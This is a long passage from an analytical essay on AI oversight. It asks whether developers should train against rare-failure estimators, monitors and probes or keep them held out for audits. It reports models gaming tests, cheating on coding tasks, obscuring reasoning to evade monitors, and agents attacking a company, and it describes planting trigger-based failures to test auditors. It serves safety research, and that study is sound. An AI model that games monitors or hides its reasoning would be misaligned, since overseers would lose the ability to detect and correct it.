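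Correcting the grader might not restore the evidence. OpenAI trains some models partly on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model could inherit an older model's tendency to leave things out. A developer that has spoiled a rare-failure estimator by training against it has a similar problem with its current model. It can train the next model from scratch without the estimate, but it can't recover independent evidence about the current one unless it has another estimator with different weaknesses, and researchers have built only a handful of estimators.

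Keeping a measurement out of training doesn't guarantee it will stay useful. Pachocki says OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on the chain of thought anyway. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the last two changes to ordinary model development. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase its control over what it writes.

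The issue became public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that outside researchers were alarmed at how much the model seemed to work out without visible reasoning. In 2025, Pachocki and around forty other researchers had asked developers to weigh losses of visible reasoning alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. A rare-failure estimator could similarly become outdated, even if nobody has trained against it. If a new architecture breaks one of the estimator's assumptions, its accuracy on older models is weak evidence that it will be accurate on the new one.

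### Rejecting models compared with penalising them

A simple example shows why rejecting a bad model can work better than penalising it. Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce aligned models, meaning models that reliably do what their developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer trained 1,000 models, each with an idea picked at random, the results would on average be:

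| | Aligned | Misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Fail | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Under retrain-and-test, the developer throws away each model that fails and trains another with a new random idea. Half of the models that pass are aligned, so the developer ends up with an aligned model 50% of the time.

Now suppose the developer penalizes models for failing the test, and the test is easy to game. For every misaligned model that fails, a very similar misaligned one passes, and gradient descent finds it. All 1,000 models then pass, but only the original 100 are aligned. Passing is no longer evidence of alignment, and the developer gets an aligned model 10% of the time.

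Both methods use the same test to get a model that passes, but rejection doesn't change the models. The developer can still recognise the 810 misaligned models that fail and discards them, whereas the penalty turns them into models that the developer can't distinguish from aligned ones.

With a rare-failure estimate, a model would pass if it scored below some limit, such as 10⁻¹². A 50% chance that a passing model is aligned would be far too low if the model might cause a catastrophe. If only 10% of models are aligned, the developer would need a test that aligned models pass 891 times as often as misaligned ones to be 99% confident in a passing model, compared with nine times as often in the example.

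### The cost of retraining and the break-even point

Only 18% of models pass, so under retrain-and-test the developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that does. There is still a 37% chance that no model has passed after five runs, and a 14% chance after ten. The process takes less compute if the developer can repeat only the last stages of training, or can spot the failure in a smaller model first.

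Penalty training needs only one run, which is an advantage when the budget is small. But if both methods get a single run, training against an easily gamed penalty is ten times as likely as retrain-and-test to release a misaligned model, and hardly more likely to release an aligned one. Retrain-and-test releases an aligned model 9% of the time, a misaligned one 9% of the time, and nothing the other 82%. Training against the penalty releases an aligned model 10% of the time and a misaligned one 90% of the time.

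The comparison changes if the penalty makes some models aligned. Let f be the share of the 810 misaligned models, the ones the test would have caught, that penalty training repairs. If every model ends up passing, the share that is aligned is

(100 + 810f) / 1,000.

If the penalty repairs a fraction f = 400/810 of those models, or about 49%, half of the passing models are aligned. If it repairs 20%, only 26% are aligned. If it repairs 80%, about 75% are aligned, and penalty training is both safer and cheaper than retraining.

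The developer can't observe f, because a repaired model and a gamed one both pass. The experiments with other safety detectors included clear successes and clear failures, so f could plausibly be above or below 49%. A developer who chooses the penalty is therefore betting that the training repairs at least about half of the bad models.

### Objections to the example

The example treats every training run as an independent draw, but runs that share data, architectures and designers are likely to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A model that passes on the first run is still 50% likely to be aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance that the second model is aligned is back to 10%. If four models fail and the fifth passes, the chance that the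 fifth is aligned is about 1 in 6,600.

A developer who keeps retraining will eventually get a passing model, even if none of the ideas work. In this extreme case, the developer ends up with an aligned model 10% of the time, which is no better than the easily gamed penalty. Retrain-and-test therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. With a limit of two runs, 37% of the models that pass are aligned. Several failures in a row also suggest that the whole family of ideas is bad, a warning the developer would never get under penalty training.

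Another objection is that the example is too optimistic about both the ideas and the test. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, then about 2% of passing models are aligned. Rejecting the models that fail doubles the developer's chances of releasing an aligned one, but nobody should release a model on those odds, so the estimate is no good as a release test. If the developer penalised the estimate in training instead, they couldn't tell whether the penalty had worked. These numbers are a reason to look for better ideas and better tests before releasing anything.

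A third objection is that no measurement is completely separate from training. Developers already reward honest answers, polite refusals and other behaviour that tends to go with alignment, and the training data may describe the tests. A rule against training on anything related to alignment would forbid most of the training that makes current models usable, so developers have to decide which measurements to train on and which to keep for evaluation.

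Bayes' rule shows what is at stake in that decision. For any training method,

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds that any model is aligned × (aligned pass rate / misaligned pass rate).

In the original example, 10% of models are aligned, and aligned models pass 9 times as often as misaligned ones, so half of the passing models are aligned. Training on a measurement usually lowers this ratio of pass rates, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. If the share rises to 40% and the ratio falls to 3, 67% of passing models are aligned. If the share rises only to 20% and the ratio falls to 2, 33% of passing models are aligned. So neither always training on a measurement nor never doing so is best in every case.

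Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* therefore allows exceptions. It suggests that researchers could study how to prevent misalignment by iterating against a detector, or even training against it, and that this would be more useful with a more robust detector. A developer who tries this can first measure the detector's pass rates on models with known faults, but those figures may no longer hold afterwards.

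This is a reason to keep whichever measurement the developer will rely on at release for evaluation only, even if the developer trains on others. Development may still affect that measurement in some respects, as long as its accuracy on earlier models remains good evidence of its accuracy on the new one.

### Choosing among models is also optimisation

Retrain-and-test still optimises against the estimate to some degree, because the developer uses the estimate to choose which model to release, and it may also affect how they train the next one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company tracks signs of misalignment during reinforcement learning and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Each modification made in response to these signs lets the measurement influence the final model.

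Suppose a developer trains 100 models and releases the one with the lowest estimated failure probability. To see how misleading that estimate is, assume that the models' true failure probabilities and the estimator's errors are independent and normally distributed in log₁₀. On that scale, each has a standard deviation of 1 (one order of magnitude), and the errors average zero.

The estimates include both kinds of variation, so their standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, orders of magnitude. The lowest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the winner's estimate is about 3.5 orders of magnitude better than average. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from errors, so on average half of the winner's lead is also error, and the winner's true failure probability is only about 1.8 orders of magnitude better than average.

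| Number of models | Apparent improvement (orders of magnitude) | True improvement (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If a typical model has a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, the model with the lowest estimate out of 100 would have an estimated probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and a true probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At a billion queries a day, the estimate implies about one catastrophe every five weeks, but the true rate would be more than one a day.

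Selection does help here, since the winner is about 60 times safer than the typical model. The developer could also correct the estimate by assuming that only half of the apparent improvement is real. But it would need to know how large the estimator's errors are compared with the real differences between models, and nobody knows this for failures too rare to count. If the errors vary by two orders of magnitude instead of one, the winner looks 5.6 orders of magnitude better than average but is only 1.1 orders better.

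The bias also occurs when the developer accepts any model whose estimate is low enough, rather than picking the lowest. Suppose the developer wants a true failure probability at least two orders of magnitude lower than average, and accepts the first model whose estimate is that low. About one model in 13 meets this limit. These models' estimates are about 2.6 orders lower than average, but their true probabilities are only 1.3 orders lower, so a typical accepted model misses the target. The developer therefore needs a stricter limit on the estimate than on the true risk.

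Occasional large errors are more dangerous than ordinary ones. Suppose the estimator fails on 1% of models and returns zero, as Wu and Hilton's methods sometimes did. Among 100 models, there is a 63% chance that at least one has an estimate of zero. A developer looking for the lowest estimate would choose that model, although it is no safer than average. The developer would do better to treat an estimate far below all the others as a possible fault in the estimator.

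Running the estimator again on the selected model can help if the error comes from random sampling, because a fresh sample is unlikely to repeat the same error. But if the error comes from a false assumption about the model, such as that two parts of a calculation are independent, the second estimate would be wrong for the same reason.

Even so, choosing among 100 finished models is much weaker optimisation than training on the estimate. Selection can favour only errors that those models already have. Gradient descent uses the estimate at every step to adjust billions of parameters, so it can create errors that no model trained without the estimate would have. OpenAI uses its alignment evaluations to track progress between model generations, and in one study, models that scored better on an evaluation also tended to behave better in real use. This is mildly reassuring about selection, but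 the study covered only behaviour common enough to count.

### What to do after a failed test

A developer that won't train against the estimate still has to do something when a model fails. It can change how it trains the next model, restrict how people use this one, or stop.

Changing the training works best when the developer can find the cause of the failure. An estimator that uses importance sampling produces examples of the failure, which may point to a fault in the training data or to a reward that the model can earn by misbehaving. OpenAI's guidelines recommend reviewing training data both by hand and with AI agents, and avoiding rewards for cheating. Fixing the data or the reward uses less of the estimator's information than training directly on its examples, which would be adversarial training and would mean the model was trained against the estimator. Redwood warns that even selecting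 against the cheating developers observe may only push a model towards cheating that is harder to see.

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose changing training so that, when a monitor catches the model cheating, what the model learns from that attempt is confined to a separate set of parameters, which are deleted after training. This could remove even cheating that the monitor missed, and the models still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. The method also needs examples of detected cheating, which a developer worried about a one-in-a-billion failure wouldn't have.

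Restricting deployment lowers the risk without changing the model. A model that causes one catastrophe a day at a billion queries a day would cause one every 2.7 years at a million queries a day. With fewer queries, the developer may also be able to monitor more closely, perhaps by running the catastrophe detector C on every output. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring of model activity involving tools adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. The developer could also limit who has access, what tools the model can use, or which kinds of input it accepts. If it limits the inputs, it should re-estimate the failure probability, since the old estimate was for a different input distribution.

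Stopping can mean halting a training run or not releasing a finished model, and OpenAI did both in 2026. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that it now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. As far as OpenAI has disclosed, none of these decisions depended on a rare-failure estimate, but they show that a developer can stop for safety reasons even when it is expensive.

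A rare-failure estimate may be less persuasive than an attack that has already happened. Redwood argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take action that requires sacrifices, and that they will want to see bad behaviour they can understand. An estimate from activation extrapolation is particularly unpersuasive because it might put the probability of catastrophe at 10⁻⁷ without producing a single example. Someone who wanted to release the model could easily dismiss the number as an error, and might be right, because current estimators are so inaccurate.

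One remedy is to use the estimate to guide a search for an input that causes the failure. Another is to agree on the response before anyone knows the result. Redwood suggests that evidence too weak to persuade everyone could still trigger a commitment the developer had already made, perhaps in a binding contract. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer could use such a document to set the highest acceptable estimate, the number of retraining attempts it will allow, and what it will do if they all fail.

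## Training on one estimator and auditing with another

A developer with two estimators can train against one and use the other to check the result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on the same choice for other safety measurements, is open to training on more of them if developers first work out which to keep for evaluation. The check is useful only if the second estimator stays accurate on a model trained to score as safe on the first. Whether it does depends on how much the two estimators have in common and how hard the developer trained against the first.

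### The procedure

The developer settles as much as possible before training starts:

1. It assigns each estimator to training or to the audit. It also writes down when training will stop and the highest audit estimate it will accept.
2. It trains the model with a penalty based only on the training estimators, and stops at the limits it set.
3. It runs the audit once, on the finished model.
4. If the audit estimate is too high, it rejects the model or restricts its use.
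5. If it uses the audit result to change the model, or the way it trains the next one, it retires that estimator from auditing and finds another for the next audit.

A developer who chooses the audit estimator after training can run every estimator on the finished model and call the most favourable one the audit. If five estimators each have a 10% chance of passing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one will pass it.

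Chen, Wen and Kirchner followed a similar procedure in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* for ten common faults, such as deception and sycophancy. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduced one fault at a time. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks and never saw an additional held-out benchmark. The researchers later used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they no longer treated it as the final test of that choice. Instead they used Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, because they had not used its results to select anything.

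They also used the computer's operating system to keep the held-out data out of the agents' reach, rather than trusting the agents to behave well. A written assignment is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research warns that developers can unintentionally put pressure on a held-out property in many ways, such as by training on material that superficially resembles a test, which may make the model better at recognising tests.

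It isn't obvious which kind of estimator to train on and which to audit with. One option is to train on activation extrapolation and audit with importance sampling, which was more accurate in Wu and Hilton's tests and produces examples of any failure it finds. But importance sampling can't check for failures that no search finds, and those are the main reason to train on extrapolation.

The opposite assignment is adversarial training followed by an audit that might detect what the search missed. Training then never directly rewards changes to the internal values used in the audit, but the audit is less accurate and produces no examples. This assignment looks somewhat safer, given how easily gradient descent defeated fixed probes in the detector experiments, but nobody appears to have tried either.

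### Limits on how hard to train

Capping the number of training steps makes sense if a model loses a fault faster than it learns to hide it. Clymer (2025) hypothesized this in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, writing that "propensities flip faster than capabilities". *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, by Aether Research, quotes a related suggestion from Clymer that making a detection tool totally inaccurate might take many hundreds of gradient steps. Aether's experiments are loosely consistent with this, since the detectors that got worse mostly did so gradually.

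These ideas concern misbehaviour that a developer has caught, and they may not hold for an estimate calculated from a model's internal values. A small shift in those values can change an extrapolated probability by orders of magnitude. The number of steps is also a poor guide to how much a model has changed unless their size is limited, because one large step can change it as much as many small ones.

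The developer can instead limit how far the model moves from its starting point, usually with a KL penalty. This does little to prevent an increase in rare failures, but it may help the audit. If the finished model's ordinary behaviour stays close to the starting model's, testing the auditor on the starting model gives better evidence that the auditor works on the finished one.

If a developer stops training once the estimate being trained against reaches a threshold, successful runs will tend to finish with that estimate near or below the threshold. The estimate is then little help in judging which of the finished models is safer, so the developer has to rely on the audit for that.

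The drawback of the limits is that training may stop while the model still has the failure. They suit a developer who expects most of the benefit of penalty training to come early. If the failure is still there when training reaches the limit, raising the limit after seeing the audit result would break the procedure.

### What makes an auditor fresh

Rerunning the same estimator with new random numbers is a weak audit. The real risk is P̂ × e × k × s, where P̂ is the estimated risk and e, k and s are the error factors for the estimator, the detector and the distribution. A new audit can check only for errors that it does not share with the estimator used in training.

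| What the audit changes | Shared error it removes | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Luck in one sample (part of e) | The method's assumptions, C and D |
| Fit of the same method, on new data | Quirks of one fitted curve or probe (part of e) | The method's assumptions, C and D |
| Estimation method | Assumptions that only the old method makes (part of e) | C and D |
| Catastrophe detector | Blind spots that only the old C has (k) | The method's assumptions and D |
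| Input distribution | Inputs missing only from the old D (s) | The method's assumptions and C |

Methods with different names can share most of their assumptions. For example, Gaussian Logit Difference and Quadratic Logit Decomposition are both forms of activation extrapolation. Similarly, if a model is trained on one of Wu and Hilton's importance samplers and audited with the other, the audit could still miss a failure that neither search can reach.

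Two estimators that use the same C will both miss any catastrophe that C misses. If training replaces catastrophes that C detects with ones it doesn't, both estimates will fall. The second estimator may even be perfectly accurate about how often C fires, because C now fires less often. In that case, agreement between the two estimates is not evidence that catastrophes have become rarer.

Changing C is hard because the new detector also has to work well. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies told by open models. On kinds of lies outside the training data, these detectors barely beat models that were only prompted to look for lies, and larger prompted models often beat the trained detectors. A developer who builds a new C from examples of known failures could likewise find that it detects unfamiliar ones poorly.

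A new input distribution may not be enough either. *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen* reports that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can lead it to obscure that reasoning on tasks it never trained on. A model that learns to game a rare-failure estimate might similarly game it on a new D if the estimator and C stay the same.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Aether Research quotes with approval, sets a higher standard. He wants developers to keep at least one test that they never train on, and to avoid training on "anything remotely similar to it". By that standard, the best auditor would differ from the trained-against estimator in method, C and D. Such an auditor is expensive, and a disagreement between the two would be hard to interpret because any of the three differences could explain it. The developer can narrow this down by changing one part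 at a time, but should do so on a model it doesn't plan to release.

### The 10-to-90 example with an audit

The example of 1,000 models, 10% of them aligned, comes from Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. The example can also illustrate how much an audit might add. Suppose penalty training repairs 20% of the 810 misaligned models that the original test would have caught, and teaches the rest to pass. That leaves 262 aligned models and 738 misaligned ones. All 1,000 pass the original test.

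Now the developer audits with a different test, which passes 90% of aligned models and catches 90% of misaligned ones. On average, 236 of the 262 aligned models pass, along with 74 of the 738 misaligned ones, so about 76% of the passing models are aligned. The developer needs about 3.2 training runs to get a model that passes.

| Procedure | Misaligned models the final test catches | Aligned among passing models | Average runs |
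|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out test, no penalty | 90% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Penalty, no audit | None | 26% | 1 |
| Penalty, then an audit | 90% | 76% | 3.2 |
| Penalty, then a weakened audit | 50% | 39% | 1.7 |
| Penalty, then a useless audit | 10% | 26% | 1.1 |
| Two independent held-out tests, no penalty | 90% each | 90% | 11.1 |

The audit that catches only 10% of misaligned models is useless because it rejects aligned models just as often. To do better than a single held-out test without a penalty, the audit must catch more than about 68% of misaligned models after training.

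Keeping both tests out of training gives the best result, a 90% chance that a released model is aligned, but takes about 11 runs. MacDermott argues that a few decent, independent detectors could together be as good as one very good detector. A developer who can afford only one run and uses the penalty and audit together will release an aligned model 24% of the time and a misaligned one 7% of the time. With two held-out tests, those figures fall to 8% and 1%. In the remaining cases the developer releases nothing.

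These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what would happen in practice. The repair rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that the penalty never makes an aligned model misaligned. It also assumes that the two tests make independent mistakes, that the audit is equally good at catching models that learned to pass the first test during training and models that would have passed anyway, and that each rejected model is replaced by a new one whose chance of success is independent of earlier attempts. If training runs tend to fail together, repeated attempts are worth less than the table suggests.

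*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* assumes the penalty works differently. In its simplest model, training eliminates the models the monitor catches and makes all the others proportionally more likely. In the 10-to-90 example, this leaves equal numbers of aligned and misaligned models, as would a repair rate of about 49%. A good audit would then raise the aligned share to 90% in only two runs.

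But the same assumption raises the chance, from 9% to 50%, that a run produces a misaligned model the monitor can't catch. The essay concludes from this simple model that developers should almost never train against such monitors, then adds a term for how well the training generalises. If developers also run an audit, the conclusion depends on how often the auditor catches misaligned models that the monitor missed.

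### Using an auditor more than once

The 3.2 runs in the example use the same audit about three times. If the developer used each failure to improve the next run and followed the procedure strictly, it would need a new auditor every time and would soon have none left. So it matters how much less useful a test becomes when a developer reuses it.

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Competitors submit models, see how they score on hidden data, and adjust their next submissions. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that these scores are fair estimates only if the model is independent of the hidden data, and that a team ends this independence as soon as it changes its model in response to a score. Scores can then keep rising while the models' real performance stays the same.

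Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to reuse hidden data safely by limiting what each answer reveals. In their Thresholdout algorithm, the analyst submits a function that gives every data point a value between 0 and 1. The algorithm compares the function's average on the training data with its average on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a small margin, such as 0.01 plus some random noise, it returns the hidden average with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

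The researchers proved that, with high probability, every answer up to that point is within a chosen tolerance of the function's true average, even if the analyst bases each question on all the earlier answers. With *n* hidden data points, the number of questions can grow exponentially in *n*, provided that the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than *n*².

This guarantee is too coarse to apply directly to rare failures. The tolerance is absolute, not proportional, and shrinks only with the square root of the number of data points. A tolerance of 10⁻⁹ would need about 10¹⁸ points, even before accounting for reuse, while ordinary testing would need about three billion failure-free runs. The method could be more useful for protecting the ordinary averages from which an estimator extrapolates, though the developer would first have to rescale the scores to a fixed range. For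 example, if sampling error moved the average score gap in Gaussian Logit Difference from 6 to 5.9 standard deviations, the estimate would only roughly double.

The same paper has a simpler result that is more useful in practice. If k bits can record all the earlier answers, the chance that the next test misleads the analyst is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be with fresh data. Suppose an audit on fresh data would pass a given bad model by chance one time in a million. After the developer has seen ten pass-or-fail answers, that chance is at most about one in a thousand. If the developer instead saw ten estimates at 10 bits each, the factor would be 2¹⁰⁰, and the bound would be useless because it would exceed 1.

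A developer who stops at the first pass is in a still better position. Before each audit, the only possible history is a string of failures, so the developer could have planned each attempt without seeing the earlier results. The chance of a false pass from bad luck in ten attempts is then at most ten times the chance in one. This is a good reason for an audit to report only pass or fail. A developer who needs to know why the model failed can ask for details, but should then retire the auditor.

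These guarantees all concern overfitting to a sample. Dwork and colleagues compare each answer with the true average of the function the analyst chose. If that function records whether C fires on inputs from D, even a perfect answer does not correct the errors in C and D.

A systematic flaw in the estimator survives in the same way. In the earlier example of conditions A and B, an estimator with unlimited hidden data would measure both rates exactly and still return 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³. The theory limits how often a developer can reuse a sample, but it gives no limit on how much they can safely train against an estimator that relies on a false assumption.

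### Whether fresh detectors keep working after training

No theory predicts whether training against one estimator will damage another, so the question needs experiments. Nobody appears to have run one with rare-failure estimates. The evidence again comes from probes and monitors, and it is mixed.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to give less toxic replies to toxic comments. They had the model write five replies to each comment and ranked them by toxicity with a text classifier, one probe or the average of ten probes, depending on the version. They then used direct preference optimization to make the model favour the least toxic reply over the most toxic. Afterwards, they tested probes fitted before training but held out from it, and new probes fitted after training. The last two columns give the probability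 that a probe ranks a toxic reply above a non-toxic one.

| Signal used in training | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | Newly fitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, the model gave toxic replies 23% of the time. Training on probes left other probes working well, which is encouraging for audits that use a newly fitted probe. Audit performance fell most when the training signal came from text and the audit used the model's internal values, the pair of methods that seem most different. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training on probe scores creates pressure to keep the features that probes use, whereas training on a text classifier doesn't.

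The results are noisy because the researchers ran each version once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts. The audits were also not fully independent, because the same text classifier supplied the labels for fitting the probes and the final count of toxic replies. The researchers therefore couldn't detect any kind of toxicity that this classifier misses.

When Wehner and Fritz instead trained the model to imitate toxic comments while penalising the probe score directly through gradient descent, newly fitted probes still scored between 0.957 and 0.973. But the model still gave toxic replies 35% of the time, compared with 38% without the penalty, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when a penalty works.

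Retraining a monitor doesn't always restore detection. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that monitors retrained afterwards also lost detection, performing only slightly better than the original.

A more direct experiment would train a model against one of several detection methods, then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour. Aether Research ran a version of this, based on project proposals from Max Heitmann, Jordan Taylor and Joshua Clymer. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems where it could cheat by writing code that passed only the visible test. In each run, they penalised the model for behaviour that one detector rated suspicious and tracked the other detectors. The detectors were two probes and two language-model monitors, one weak and one strong, each of which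 read either the model's output alone or its reasoning as well.

Training against one detector often damaged others. Training against a probe made all the language-model monitors considerably worse at separating cheating from honest work, and may have affected them even more than it affected the other probe. Training against the weak monitors damaged the probes, but training against a strong monitor seemed to improve most of the other detectors. The researchers say they could not have predicted whether training against monitors would help or harm the probes, or whether training against probes would help or harm the monitors.

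The strong monitors were hard to fool. In the few cases where they began to rate cheating as slightly less suspicious, the weaker detectors' ratings fell by at least as much. If that pattern holds, a weak auditor adds little protection once a model has learned to fool the stronger detector it was trained against. A developer that uses its best estimator for training may therefore have no estimator left that is good enough for the audit.

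In the worst case that Aether describes, a model trained against a weak monitor began to claim hundreds of times that its code was perfect, including in honest answers. The strong monitor that read the model's reasoning had been held out of training, but it now scored honest work as suspicious, and its probability of ranking a cheating answer above an honest one fell from 0.996 to 0.810. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the monitor is set to pass 90% of honest answers, the share of cheating it catches falls from about 99% to about 49%. If an audit of whole models weakened to that level, the 76% in the 10-to-90 example would fall to just under 40%.

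Aether's study used one model and one type of task, and many of its estimates have wide error bars. The researchers think that a developer who trains against language-model monitors and audits with probes, or the reverse, will often be fine. But they advise against relying on a held-out detector without evidence or a theoretical reason to expect that it will still work after the training.

They also distinguish between training that degrades a detector and training that evades it. A degraded detector no longer separates cheating from honest work. If the detector has been evaded, it still scores cheating as more suspicious than honest work, but the scores are lower than before, so cheating falls below the old threshold. Evasion seemed to spread to held-out detectors more than degradation did. This is fairly good news for ordinary monitors, because a developer can respond to evasion by collecting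 new examples of cheating and honest work and resetting the threshold.

Evasion would be harder to correct for in a rare-failure audit. The developer compares the estimate with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻¹², and this comparison is useful only if the estimate is roughly accurate. If training lowers the audit estimate a thousandfold for safe and dangerous models alike, the audit can still rank them correctly but pass models that it should reject. To correct the limit, the developer would need to know the true failure rates of other models trained in the same way.

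## Checking the audit before trusting it

A low audit estimate can mean that the model is safe or that the audit has stopped working. Anyone judging the developer's claim, such as a regulator or board member, therefore needs evidence about whether the audit works as well as its result. A sensible first check is direct sampling, which needs no estimator, followed by checks that reach lower probabilities but rest on more assumptions.

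### Counting failures directly

If a model gets through n independent trials without a failure, ordinary testing can rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. A model that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n, which is roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small and falls to 5% when np is about 3.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate and a billion queries |
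|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 |
| 10 million | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 300 |
| 2³² (about 4.3 billion) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7 |
| 3 trillion | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |

Wu and Hilton could run 2³² trials because their models were tiny. Three trillion trials would equal more than eight years of use at a billion queries a day. Measuring a rate takes more trials than ruling it out. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates that measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ to within about 10% takes 10¹¹ samples, about 30 times as many as a developer needs to rule that rate out.

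The trials have to be independent draws from D. A developer who samples 1,000 replies to each of 100 prompts has 100,000 replies but only 100 draws. If the failure depends on the prompt, the result shows only that fewer than about 3% of prompts cause it.

The number of candidate models tested matters too. If ten candidates each fail at a rate of 3/n, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through n trials without a failure.

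Direct sampling avoids the estimator's errors but is still subject to errors in C and D. If C catches only half of all catastrophes, the bound on the true rate doubles to 6/n. If C has only a one-in-a-million chance of catching a catastrophe, which Mark Xu thought might be enough, 100,000 clean trials give no bound. The trials also can't cover inputs missing from D or show what a model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

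Sampling is better at refuting an audit than at confirming one. If an audit's estimate of 10⁻⁷ is correct, 100,000 trials have only a 1% chance of producing any failures, so even one failure is strong evidence that the estimate is too low. Seeing no failures is much weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because a model with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, ten times the estimate, would also produce none about 90% of the time.

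### Testing the auditor on less rare failures

Many failures are common enough to count. *Gram* (2026), a study of sabotage by AI agents, found that Google's Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated tasks. A developer can run the auditor on failures like these, compare its estimates with the counts, and repeat the comparison after penalty training.

Suppose a milder version of the catastrophe happens once in 1,000 queries before training. In 100,000 trials, the developer counts about 100 cases, enough to measure the rate to within about 10%. The auditor's estimate is 2 × 10⁻³, twice the true rate. After training, the developer counts 50 cases in another 100,000 trials, but the auditor's estimate is now 10⁻⁵, which is 50 times too low. A comparison made only before training would have missed this change.

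Penalty training rewards errors in the estimate for the failure it targets, so the auditor may be wrong about that failure even if it remains accurate on unrelated ones. A milder version of the targeted failure that the penalty also covered is therefore a better test of the auditor than an unrelated failure.

If the penalty works, however, the milder failure may become too rare to count. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* avoids this problem for one simple kind of event, the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in a reply. At each step of an ordinary reply, the researchers record the probability the model assigns to the token, and they sum these probabilities until the token appears. Even a reply that never contains the token therefore contributes to the total. This gave reliable reference values for events as rare as 10⁻⁹, with standard errors of about 1% for the rarest.

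They used these values to test an importance sampling method that alters the model's weights to make the event more common. For events rarer than 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2 Small, 95% of the estimates were typically within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the reference value. An auditor could be tested in the same way on a model trained with a penalty. But outputting a chosen token is a much simpler event than a catastrophe, so an estimator that passes this test may still be inaccurate for catastrophes.

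We can only assume an auditor is accurate outside the range where someone has checked it, so it helps to see how its errors change as failures get rarer. If an auditor is off by a factor of 2 at 10⁻³, 4 at 10⁻⁴ and 8 at 10⁻⁵, and the pattern continues, it will be off by a factor of about 1,000 at 10⁻¹².

Eshra and colleagues suggest training on the severe examples that their method finds, then estimating the probability of the same event again to see whether it has fallen. The second estimate would come from an estimator that had already influenced training. The developer should therefore also count the failures directly, which is possible in the range they studied.

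Comparing an audit's forecasts with actual use is another way to test it. D. Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. When the rate of an unwanted behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time. For a new model, this evidence has to come from earlier releases, and it covers only behaviour common enough to be counted in actual use.

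### Planting failures at a known rate

A developer can test the auditor on much rarer failures by planting them in a copy of the model. For example, the developer might train the copy to delete a user's files whenever a prompt contains three particular code words. If each word appears independently in one prompt in 1,000, all three appear together in one prompt in a billion. The developer then runs 1,000 prompts that contain all three words. If the copy deletes the files in 900 of those runs, the planted failure has a rate of 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per prompt, and the developer knows this without waiting for the failure to happen by chance.

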